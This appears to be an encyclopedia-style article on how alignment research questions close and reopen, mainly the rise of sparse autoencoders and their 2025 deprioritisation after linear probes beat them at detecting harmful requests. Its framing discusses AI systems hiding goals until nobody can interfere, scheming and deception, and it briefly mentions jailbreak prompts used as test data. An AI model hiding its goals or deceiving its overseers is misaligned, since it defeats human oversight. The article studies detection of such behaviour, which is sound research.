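# Reopening of apparently settled questions in alignment research

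## What it means for a research question to be settled and then reopened

A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that learns to break the internal activity of a language model into parts that people can label. By 2024 it was the default tool for studying what goes on inside such models. In 2025 Google DeepMind's team deprioritized basic research on the method after much simpler classifiers beat it at a practical task. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review from July 2026, still counts sparse autoencoders among the most promising responses to a central problem of the field, but finds them weak for controlling or editing a model.

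Alignment researchers have several times reopened questions that had seemed settled. Some of these questions concerned a method, others an explanation or a supposed obstacle. Whether the earlier agreement was a mistake depends on what people had agreed on and their reasons, so "settled" and "reopened" both need fairly exact definitions.

### Alignment and the inside of a network

*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) defines alignment research as the attempt to get artificial systems to pursue the objectives people actually have in mind for them. That definition hides considerable disagreement. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three ideals that go by the name. The first is reliability, which means that the system does the tasks its users set. The second judges deployed systems by their effect on society, such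 as whether they spread misinformation or entrench bias. The third is avoiding takeover, which means that very capable future systems should not pursue goals hostile to people, or hide such goals until nobody can interfere. The phrase "AI alignment" first came into use around 2016 for this third ideal. The ideals can conflict. A model that makes fewer false statements is more reliable and probably better for society, but somebody worried about takeover may object that it is also more competent and no safer.

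The worry about hidden goals is a large part of why alignment researchers care what happens inside a model. A system that had learned to hide its goals would produce exactly the outputs that earn reward, so it would pass any test of behaviour. The only way to catch it would be to look at whatever drives its choices. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. There is plenty to study because, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, developers design the training process but the network learns its own mechanisms.

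A neural network consists of simple units, or neurons, arranged in layers, and it learns by adjusting the connections between them. Given a text, each layer computes a list of numbers called its activation. Researchers treat this list as a point in activation space, which has one dimension for each number. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the text being in French. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things, so researchers can't assume that each neuron stands for one feature. Instead, they often model a feature as a direction in activation space, which is a particular weighted mix of neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

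If features are directions, researchers can detect them with a linear probe and change them by steering. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations with labelled examples. It learns a list of weights *w* and a constant *b*. For an activation *a*, it computes *w·a + b* by multiplying each entry of the activation by its weight, adding up the results and adding the constant. A total above zero might mean "harmful request" and a total below zero "harmless". To steer the model, the researcher replaces *a* with *a + αv*, where *v* is the direction of some feature and *α* sets the strength of the change (a negative *α* reduces the feature). The model then continues from the altered activation.

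Probes can appear to find features that a model does not have. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a model with one direction for "red" and another for "triangle". A probe along the sum of the two would appear to have found a "red triangle" feature, though the model has none. Probes also need a new set of labelled examples for every concept. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary and rebuilds each activation from a few active entries, called latents, in the hope that each latent matches one feature. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), whose text first appeared in 2024, presents training the autoencoder as a one-time step that yields millions of features.

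Researchers test whether an attractive tool is useful by trying it on a downstream task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the DeepMind team behind the 2025 decision, define this as a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability; theirs was detecting harmful requests. Researchers then compare the tool with a baseline, the simplest competing method. A weak baseline can make almost any tool look good. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, report that sparse autoencoders looked promising for spotting poor datasets until simple methods achieved similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, their informal account of the work, reports that this happened repeatedly and that the researchers had wanted the method to succeed.

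A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer, as distinct from what it computes. According to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these intermediate steps can improve accuracy and indicate how the model arrived at its answer. Researchers dispute how well they indicate this.

### How questions close

Philosophers and historians of science call the end of a dispute "closure". *Scientific controversies* (Engelhardt and Caplan, 1987) uses the term for the conclusion, ending or resolution of a controversy. The book came out of a project from 1978 to 1982 that involved more than thirty scholars, including the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and Ernan McMullin. Beauchamp's chapter, *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), treats closure as an outcome that a dispute can reach without arriving at the truth.

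*¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?* (Vallverdú, 2005) summarises McMullin's classification, in which a controversy may end in three ways: resolution, through evidence and reasoning; closure in a narrow sense, through outside factors such as law or politics; or abandonment. Beauchamp's more complex classification distinguishes five forms.

Sound argument closes a question when the parties agree on the answer because they agree on the facts. Edmond Halley predicted that the comet of 1682 would return around the end of 1758, and it did, which left little to dispute.

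*Controversy and Closure* (Beder, 1991) quotes Beauchamp's view that a consensus need not be correct or even well defended, so long as people agree that one position has overwhelmed the others. Beder writes about the sewage on Sydney's beaches, and the engineers of the city's Water Board are a fair example. Some of them at first doubted that longer ocean outfalls were the best solution, but by the time the Board presented the plan to the public, there was no sign of disagreement.

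Procedural closure comes when people follow rules fixed in advance and accept the result. Astronomers voted in 2006 to stop counting Pluto as a planet, which ended the matter officially but left a number of astronomers unpersuaded. Negotiation produces a compromise that nobody has to consider the best answer. In Sydney, for example, government bodies negotiated standards for water quality.

A controversy can also end through loss of interest, which Beauchamp calls natural death and McMullin calls abandonment. The participants move on or die without resolving it. Vallverdú's example is the dispute between the anatomists Cajal and Golgi over whether the nervous system consists of separate cells, though it is not a very clean one, since later microscopy confirmed Cajal's view.

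Engelhardt and Caplan, who merge the two lists, also include a category for force, in which an authority decides the question or the money stops. Vallverdú tells how Harvey Wiley, a US government chemist, warned Theodore Roosevelt in 1907 that saccharin was harmful. Roosevelt, whose doctor was giving him saccharin every day, replied that anybody who thought it injurious was an idiot. Vallverdú adds his own category, mimetic closure, in which one body adopts another's result without checking it. When the United States banned the sweetener cyclamate in 1969, the Swedish and Finnish authorities were preparing to follow three days later, with no tests of their own. A research community does much the same thing when it takes up a method because a respected laboratory uses it.

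Only closure by sound argument guarantees that evidence settled the question, and from outside it can be hard to tell which form of closure has occurred. Beder warns that a government may impose a decision by force and present it as the product of sound argument. She also observes that closure has levels. In Sydney the engineers agreed first, then the officials and politicians. The public was supposed to agree last, but it did not. With construction of the outfalls well under way, almost a quarter of a million people gathered at Bondi Beach on Good Friday 1989 to protest against the pollution. Saccharin has an even longer record of reopening. European governments that had banned it brought it back in both world wars, when sugar was short, and banned it again in between. Its safety came into question once more in the United States in 1977.

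All these writers assume that there was a controversy to close. McMullin also requires that substantial parts of the community see merit on both sides. Alignment research often does not fit this assumption, because researchers can converge on a method without anyone arguing the other side at length. As late as February 2025, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* noted how few negative results there were about sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks.

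A broader definition therefore works better for this field. A question is closed when a research community stops treating it as open, for whatever reason. Closure is premature if it comes before anyone has gathered the evidence to justify it, even if the accepted answer later turns out to be correct. A closed or nearly closed question is reopened when researchers start actively disputing it again.

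### Four things that can look settled

"The field has settled on sparse autoencoders" could mean at least four things, and people who argue about it do not always mean the same one.

When a question about an interpretability method seems settled, researchers may have accepted any of four things. One is a claim about the world, for instance that language models contain a definite set of concepts for the method to find. Another is an explanation, such as that neurons are polysemantic because of superposition. A third is a judgement that the method is useful, meaning that it does something on real tasks that a baseline does not. The fourth is a view about where effort should go, which depends on usefulness but also on what else a team might do with its time. McMullin sorts controversies into those of fact, theory and principle, plus mixtures. Facts and theories correspond well enough to claims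 and explanations, but the scheme has no obvious place for the question of what a team should work on next, and in alignment research the answer to that question is often the first to change.

In the DeepMind decision, Smith and colleagues reversed a research priority without settling the scientific questions behind it. They judged that sparse autoencoders had some use but were unlikely to transform interpretability, and that the field had probably over-invested in them. They were unsure whether a set of "true concepts" exists in a model at all. They also did not establish why the autoencoder did worse than the probe. The model may have no basic concept of harmful intent, in which case the autoencoder may have been working as intended while the probe picked up a blend of many concepts. Or the model may have the concept and the autoencoder may be bad at learning it. The decision therefore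 did not refute superposition.

Researchers can also agree on which questions to study without agreeing on the answers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists topics for research, from assessing loss-of-control risk to verifying finished systems. Researchers can endorse such a list because nobody knows the answers yet.

### What counts as a reopening

A disagreement among researchers counts as a reopening only if there are documented signs of earlier near-agreement, a challenge that can be dated, and a visible change in what researchers then said or did. Most disagreements don't meet all three conditions.

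Sparse autoencoders pass the test for a question that was settled and then reopened. In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing further basic science on them. Negative results in early 2025 challenged that approach, and the same team then publicly changed its priorities. The meaning of "alignment" fails the test because the competing ideals that Jha and colleagues describe have never come close to merging. A critical paper, however good, also fails if it changes nobody's statements or plans. So does a topic that researchers merely stop discussing, because a visible change without a challenge may only reflect a loss of interest.

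Near-agreement is the hardest condition to apply. In 2023 *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* called mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to work out the mechanisms a network has learned, "young and pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it had no shared framework of theory and method. Agreement in such a field is usually partial. The January 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues has more than two dozen authors, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, with a notice that its views are not necessarily those of any one author. It lists as an open problem the lack of solid theoretical foundations for current methods of decomposing networks, including sparse autoencoders. The negative results of Kantamneni and colleagues appeared a month later.

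The believers and the doubters were partly the same people. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is an author of that review, of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and of the DeepMind team's statement. The method remained influential after the decision. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (February 2026) identifies four meanings of "feature" in use (a neuron, a direction, an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and a component of a circuit) and describes the dictionary entry as the dominant one.

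Saying that "the field agreed" is not very informative without saying how many groups shared the view, which of the four things they agreed about, and whether they defended it as a finding or simply acted on it, since people can work on an idea without believing it. For sparse autoencoders, researchers agreed strongly about where to put effort, but much less about whether the latents were the concepts the model really uses.

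## How sparse autoencoders became the standard interpretability method, 2022 to 2024

Researchers adopted the sparse autoencoder to find the overlapping directions that superposition implies. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, proposed training models without superposition, finding the directions afterwards with dictionary learning, or combining the two. Dictionary learning, an older family of methods, describes data as sums of a few entries from a long learned list. Anthropic's team spent a good deal of time trying to build models without superposition before giving up. Meanwhile, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge circulated an interim report on the sparse autoencoder, a particularly simple form of dictionary learning. By mid-2024, researchers were using sparse autoencoders on GPT-4.

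### The algorithm

A sparse autoencoder processes one activation at a time. Call the activation *x*. The first half, the encoder, computes how strongly each latent is active:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

The encoder subtracts a fixed offset, *b_d*, from the activation. The matrix *W_e* has one row of weights for each latent, so multiplying by it gives one weighted sum per latent, and *b_e* adds a constant to each sum. ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero. The result, *f*, is a list of strengths, most of them zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from that list:

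x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of *W_d* is one latent's direction in activation space. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's strength, sums the results and adds back the offset.

To train the autoencoder, researchers run a language model over a large body of text, save the activations from one layer, and adjust the weights to reduce the average value of a loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

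The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The directions have a fixed length of one because otherwise training could lower the penalty without making the latents sparser, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match. A person or another language model labels the latents only after training, by looking at the texts that activate each one and proposing a description.

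To see what the penalty does, suppose activations have only two dimensions and the dictionary has three directions, spaced evenly around a circle: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other, so they overlap. In this example, the offsets are zero, the encoder uses the same three directions as its rows of weights, and λ is 0.1.

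If the activation is (2, 0), the three weighted sums are 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU turns them into the strengths (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns 2 × d₁ = (2, 0), so the error is zero and the loss is just the penalty, 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The strengths (3, 1, 1) would also rebuild (2, 0) exactly, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. Only the penalty favors the first set of strengths, since it would be 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for the second.

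The penalty also biases the encoder toward outputting strengths that are slightly too low, an effect known as shrinkage. If the encoder outputs a strength of 1.95 instead of 2, the squared error rises to 0.0025 but the penalty falls to 0.195, so the loss drops from 0.2 to 0.1975.

Now suppose two features occur together, giving the activation d₁ + d₂ = (0.5, 0.87). The weighted sums are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the encoder activates the right two latents but at half their true strength. The reconstruction is half as long as it should be, with a squared error of 0.25. No encoder weights would get all the single features and all the pairs right with this dictionary. The method works to the extent that features are rare enough not to interfere much.

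In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) preferred the sparse autoencoder to stronger dictionary learning algorithms, partly because it can handle billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot access.

### Small models, 2023

Two papers in the autumn of 2023 made the case for the method. The earlier, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), came from a group mostly outside the large laboratories. The group trained autoencoders on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. A training run took less than an hour on one GPU, so almost anyone in the field could use the method.

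An automated score measured how readable the latents were. GPT-4 wrote a description of each latent from text fragments that strongly activated it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's activation on other fragments, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. On average, the latents scored far better than neurons, random directions or the components found by two older statistical methods, but their scores were still modest. The first five latents in one dictionary, which were not hand-picked, scored between −0.11 (described as "actions performed by a subject or object") and 0.57 (described as the number 5, plus some names and nouns). The latents' advantage over the alternatives also shrank in later layers and had nearly disappeared by the last.

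Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the latents affected the model's behaviour. They used sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with the other name. They needed to edit fewer latents than statistical components to shift the model's answer. However, replacing one layer's activations with their reconstructions raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40, so the autoencoder was losing a good deal of the information the model used.

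A few weeks later Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which studied a transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) with a single layer of 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents on eight billion activations, and closely examined one with 4,096 latents. One latent responded mainly to Arabic script, and no single neuron did anything similar. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the places where the latent was active and 98% of those where it was strongly active.

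To check whether the typical latent was this easy to interpret, one author rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median latent scored 12. The study was small and had only one rater, but it avoided a common flaw by sampling weak activations as well as strong ones. An automated test gave a similar result. When given a description of a latent, a language model was right 74% of the time about which tokens (words or pieces of words) the latent made more likely, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

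It was harder to say how much of the layer the dictionary explained. Deleting the layer made the model's predictions worse, and replacing its activations with the dictionary's reconstructions instead avoided 79% of that worsening. Bricken and colleagues said this figure should be taken with "a significant grain of salt". They had looked for some time for a single measure of whether an autoencoder was working, but had not found a satisfactory one.

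Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who commented on the paper, reported that its core results seemed to replicate on another one-layer model. He also found that more than half of his latents were almost never active and that nearly all of these shared the same encoder direction, but he could not work out what it meant.

*Decomposing Language Models into Understandable Components*, Anthropic's public summary, made a stronger claim than the paper. It described the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models as "engineering rather than science". Training larger autoencoders was an engineering problem, but whether the latents were the right units was still a scientific question, which the paper had left open.

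### Large models and better trade-offs, 2024

Much of the work in 2024 addressed the trade-off, shown in the example above, between using few latents at once and rebuilding activations accurately. A design that gives a smaller error for the same number of active latents looks like clear progress.

The Gated variant, from Google DeepMind, is designed to reduce shrinkage. One part of the encoder decides which latents are active and another estimates how strongly, and the penalty applies only to the first. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, reports tests on models of up to seven billion parameters, in which the Gated design needed about half as many active latents for comparable accuracy. Members of the research team and their colleagues also rated whether latents were interpretable, answering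 "no", "maybe" or "yes" without knowing which design each latent came from. With these answers scored as 0, 1 and 2, the Gated latents averaged 0.13 higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06), so the gain in interpretability was small and possibly nonexistent. Nobody had measured how useful the latents were, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues noted that there was no consensus on how to do so.

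TopK, OpenAI's variant, drops the penalty. It keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. With *k* = 1, the activation (2, 0) in the example yields a strength of exactly 2, with no shrinkage. A third variant, JumpReLU, gives each latent a threshold and leaves a strength unchanged if it exceeds that threshold. The Gated encoder with shared weights is a version of JumpReLU.

In May 2024 Anthropic applied the original design to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, all trained on the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on any token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning they never activated over ten million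 tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

One latent responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers held the latent at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version, known as Golden Gate Claude.

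Another latent responded to errors in computer code. It was active on a misspelt variable name in three programming languages and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Holding its activation high made the model invent an error message for correct code. Holding it low made the model predict the output that faulty code would have given without the fault. This is much better evidence than a list of matching texts, because the label led to correct predictions about behaviour in both directions. But the researchers had selected these latents for having clear interpretations, and they had no rigorous way to measure how often a latent is inactive when its concept is present. They also warned that a latent for deception might only show that a model can represent lying, not that it lies.

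In June, OpenAI's Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations and reduced the share of dead latents to 7%. Reconstruction error fell predictably as the dictionary grew. When the reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on the kind of measure that had given Anthropic 79% the year before. The two results are consistent because that measure compares reconstructing the activations with deleting them, which does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

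### Why readable latents need not be the model's concepts

By 2024, the case for sparse autoencoders rested on four results: people could interpret the latents, steering with them worked, automated scores were good, and the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction kept improving. These results were real, but they can all be explained without assuming that the model uses the latents as its own concepts.

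How interpretable a latent seems depends heavily on which activations one looks at. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, by someone whose own team had trained similar autoencoders, pointed out that, by Anthropic's own ratings, the typical text that activates the Golden Gate latent has nothing to do with the bridge. The label fits only the strongest activations, which by a rough reading of the graph were under a tenth of the total. The writer compared this to calling water "the drowning liquid". A colleague fairly replied that strong activations also have the most effect on what the model does. The criticism still matters for safety, because an alarm based on the code-error latent would either go off constantly or, with a higher threshold, miss real errors.

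Automated scores share this weakness. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" scored well, even though the latent was inactive in many of the cases it covers. They expected this problem to get worse as dictionaries grew and latents became more specific. Google DeepMind's team thought automated scoring gave some useful signal but might introduce systematic biases.

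Steering is better evidence because it shows that a direction affects the output, but many different directions can have the same effect. If the model represents the Golden Gate Bridge, San Francisco and famous landmarks separately, a direction that blends the three would also make it talk about the bridge. Pushing a latent to ten times its maximum also puts the model in a state it never reaches by itself. Google DeepMind's team tried building steering directions out of latents and found that this sometimes beat existing methods and sometimes worked poorly.

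The trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity is the weakest guide of the four. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could assign a separate latent to every possible activation. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent at a time, but researchers would learn nothing from it about the model's structure.

The sparsity penalty can produce misleading latents in ordinary dictionaries too. If the earlier model's directions for "red" and "triangle" are at right angles and both are present at strength 1, two separate latents rebuild the activation at a penalty of 2λ. A single "red triangle" latent pointing halfway between those directions rebuilds it equally well at strength √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. If red triangles are common enough, training will favour this latent even though the model has no such concept.

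Something like this may have happened in Anthropic's one-layer model, where one large dictionary contained over a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics. Bricken and colleagues considered whether the sparsity penalty had created these latents. They thought the more likely explanation, at least in part, was that the model treated these cases separately, since that would let it predict the next word more precisely.

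The latents could also reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model had learned. Bricken and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the model's weights and training a new autoencoder on the result. It mostly found latents for single tokens and latents that nobody could interpret, so the original latents clearly depended in part on what the model had learned. They also compared two models trained on the same data from different random starting points. The typical latent in one had a close match in the other, with a median correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This makes it unlikely that the latents are accidents of one training run. It is weaker evidence that they are the model's basic units, because the two models shared an architecture and training data, and the autoencoder might impose the same artificial divisions on both.

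Dictionaries of different sizes agreed less well. A 512-latent dictionary for Anthropic's small model had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A 4,096-latent dictionary had three, for letters, digits, and strings that encoded ordinary text, and larger dictionaries had many more. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting and suggested that smaller dictionaries give a coarser summary of the same underlying features, which would make the splitting harmless and even convenient. But Cunningham and colleagues had varied the sparsity penalty and found no natural stopping point, which they took as some evidence that no single correct decomposition exists.

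A critic of *Scaling Monosemanticity* took 22 safety-related latents from the 1-million-latent dictionary and looked for them in Anthropic's published list for the 34-million-latent dictionary. Only 7 had related latents there, though a reader objected that the list was probably incomplete, so the true figure may well be higher. *Towards Monosemanticity* had taken an "agnostic position" on whether models are really made of features or features are just a convenient description, and nothing published in 2024 gave a strong reason to abandon that position.

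### Enumerative safety

This uncertainty mattered because some researchers hoped to use a complete dictionary for enumerative safety, an idea that goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition*. If they could list every feature in a model, they could make claims about what the model will never do, and catch dangers that nobody had thought to test for. For example, an auditor could find the features involved in deception and check that they play no part in the model's behaviour, or rule deception out if there were no such features. Cunningham and colleagues called this "an ambitious dream" and hoped that their work was a step towards it.

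Unsupervised methods are appealing because they may find things nobody was looking for, which a probe could not do because it needs labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders did this on a small scale, finding a latent for base64 strings that contain readable text, which nobody at Anthropic had expected.

A guarantee requires much more than discoveries, though. The list of features would have to be complete, since a missing one might be dangerous. The labels would have to be right, even for weak activations, and checking them thoroughly would be expensive. Bricken and colleagues estimated that using a language model to simulate 100,000 latents from their descriptions would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for a single passage of 4,096 tokens. The reconstruction would also have to be nearly perfect, since the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct could include a harmful computation. The autoencoders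 for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 fell far short of that accuracy.

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a late-2023 online exchange between Nanda, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, the sceptical side argued that even explaining a model completely in understandable parts might not rule out scheming, because the scheming could arise from how the parts interact. The side defending the field was also fairly pessimistic about enumerative safety, and thought it would require explaining something like 99.9% of the model.

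### How close the field came to agreement

By the end of 2024, the three best-known AI laboratories had all invested heavily in sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's interpretability team described scaling them as a major priority, and Google DeepMind's team had focused both its main goals on them. OpenAI's work came from the interpretability group of its Superalignment team. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) lists thirteen variants of the basic design and describes how the method spread steadily from GPT-2 and Pythia to large commercial models and then to open ones, including Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1.

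Public tools made it easy for others to start working with sparse autoencoders. Anthropic published a browser for its latents, and Nanda published a tutorial with two trained autoencoders. OpenAI released its code and a full set of autoencoders for GPT-2. Google DeepMind followed with Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2. Many students used these releases to study latents without training anything themselves.

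Researchers who adopted sparse autoencoders had more to go on than the prestige of one laboratory. Cunningham's group and Anthropic had reached similar results independently, and Nanda had replicated them before most people had read them. But the replicated finding was that latents are easier to read than neurons. Neurons were a natural comparison for people worried about superposition, but beating them is a weak test for anyone who wants to detect deception, where the obvious alternative is a probe.

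The participants in the 2023 exchange had discussed this case. One suggested watching for latents related to murder or deception while asking a model innocent questions. Another replied that training a probe for the purpose would be more effective, and that the autoencoder would add little unless researchers also studied how its latents were connected. The response was that a probe was the obvious thing to try first, although a latent might deserve somewhat more trust if researchers could find one.

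Their main disagreement was about how much of a model an explanation has to cover. GPT-2 is far less capable than GPT-4 but comes most of the way to matching it at predicting text, because so much of prediction is grammar and common phrases. An explanation that recovers 90% of GPT-4's performance might therefore leave out everything that makes GPT-4 worrying. Greenblatt put the necessary figure at around 99%, and the sceptics wanted researchers to report results in terms of training compute, as Gao and colleagues did half a year later. By that measure, OpenAI's largest autoencoder preserved the equivalent of a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. Nanda's side answered that the dangerous differences between models might lie in a few crucial places, which an explanation could capture without covering the rest. The two sides did not resolve the disagreement, but the sceptics still thought it reasonable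 to put some resources into the field, as long as researchers compared its methods with simpler ones.

In December 2024 Nanda gave an invited talk, *Sparse Autoencoders: Assessing the evidence* (2024), at a workshop of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. In the abstract, he called the method "a big focus" of recent work in the field and promised to discuss its biggest problems. Within a few months, his team at Google DeepMind published the comparison with probes.

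## The tests on practical tasks and the 2025 decision to deprioritise

Google DeepMind's team published its comparison of sparse autoencoders with probes in March 2025. A classifier had to decide from a chat model's activations whether the user wanted help with something harmful. A request still counted as harmful if the user had disguised it well enough for the model to comply. Smith and colleagues chose this task because it is easy to score and people outside interpretability care about it. They also thought sparse autoencoders might have an edge.

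### Detecting harmful intent

The team expected sparse autoencoder probes to hold up better than linear probes on unfamiliar prompts, and linear probes to do at least as well on prompts like the training data. A linear probe has a weight for every number in the activation, so it can fit accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples it was trained on. A probe restricted to a few sparse autoencoder latents is much less able to do this. If the latents stand for concepts such as danger or violence, a handful of them should capture what makes a request harmful without also capturing the accidental differences.

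They ran the test on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless instructions from another, and 1,014 more were for validation. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from different datasets, including one of prompts that look toxic but are harmless. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks (text meant to get a model past its refusals, such as a role-play scenario) to some harmful requests. They also turned some harmful-looking prompts into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The out-of-distribution set used styles of jailbreak and harmless rewording that were absent from the training set.

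The team scored each classifier by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 out of distribution. The best single latent could not fit the training data. Probes using about 20 latents fit it and did well on the validation set, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe out of distribution, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

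Most of the gap between the autoencoder and the linear probe closed with five or more latents, and the remainder was small in absolute terms. But the probe takes far less compute because it doesn't require training a dictionary first, so nearly matching it was still a poor result for the autoencoder.

The team suspected their autoencoders were at fault, because the training data was ordinary text and not the model's conversations. They trained new autoencoders on chat data and also fine-tuned the old ones. Both approaches helped by about the same amount, and fine-tuning closed roughly half the gap. Further variations in the fine-tuning made no clear difference, though the experiment may have been too noisy to detect one.

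Sparse autoencoders did help find mistakes in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, because the harmful examples were all instructions. The team doubted that they would have noticed this with linear probes alone, without reading through the data. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. This put the autoencoders at somewhat of a disadvantage, because a linear probe trained on the uncleaned data would presumably have learned those differences and transferred less well.

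### Probing in harder conditions

One task can easily be a bad match for a method. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which appeared a month earlier, covers 113 classification datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. Kantamneni and colleagues expected sparse autoencoders to do worse than linear probes when there were plenty of clean examples, since the latents carry less information than the activations, so they looked for conditions in which a linear probe would struggle. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class up to nineteen times as common as the other, flipped up to half of the labels, or changed the kind of text between training and testing.

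They also tested whether a practitioner would gain anything from having sparse autoencoders available, using a procedure they called the "quiver of arrows". A practitioner picks whichever of five standard methods does best on validation data, then records its score on the test data. The researchers repeated this with autoencoder probes added to the five methods. Any rise in the test score would be the practical value of adding the probes.

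With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, the score did not change meaningfully. Where labels were noisy or the test text differed from the training text, validation data would have been misleading, so the researchers compared an autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe, and logistic regression did better. For example, a latent for mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 at finding the phrase "living room" in English sentences. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its score dropped to 0.64, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

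Some results had looked much better at first. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels describe three gains that disappeared:

- Autoencoder probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, but only when the researchers picked the best method by looking at the test scores. Picking by validation score, as a practitioner would have to, removed the advantage.
- Latents exposed flaws in datasets. One showed that machine-written texts in a dataset usually ended with a full stop and human-written ones with a space. Then Nanda suggested running an ordinary probe over a large body of text to see what it responded to, and this revealed the same flaw.
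- Taking each latent's highest value across the whole prompt, instead of its value on the last token, raised the share of datasets on which autoencoder probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. The researchers then gave the baseline a way to use the whole prompt too, by letting it learn which tokens to weigh most. The share dropped to 8.7%.

The last of these may explain why an Anthropic team reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes in 2024. That team used a single dataset, and its baseline took the maximum of each raw activation entry across the prompt, which works poorly. Kantamneni and colleagues could not check this explanation because they did not have the dataset.

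The autoencoder kept some advantage over the simpler method for finding flaws in data. Kantamneni and Engels found flaws considerably easier to spot with existing latents and labels, and they thought their ordinary probe would miss a flaw that was only the second or third strongest pattern in the data. They also compared eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found at most a slight upward trend in probing performance, which was not statistically significant. The designs had improved considerably on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction over the same period, so that trade-off was evidently a poor guide to usefulness.

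### Steering

Golden Gate Claude had made steering the best-known use of sparse autoencoders. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering systematically on two sizes of Gemma 2. They took 500 concepts from the published labels of Google DeepMind's autoencoders and had a language model write 144 training examples for each. They then compared how well different methods detected a concept in a text and got the model to bring the concept into its answers.

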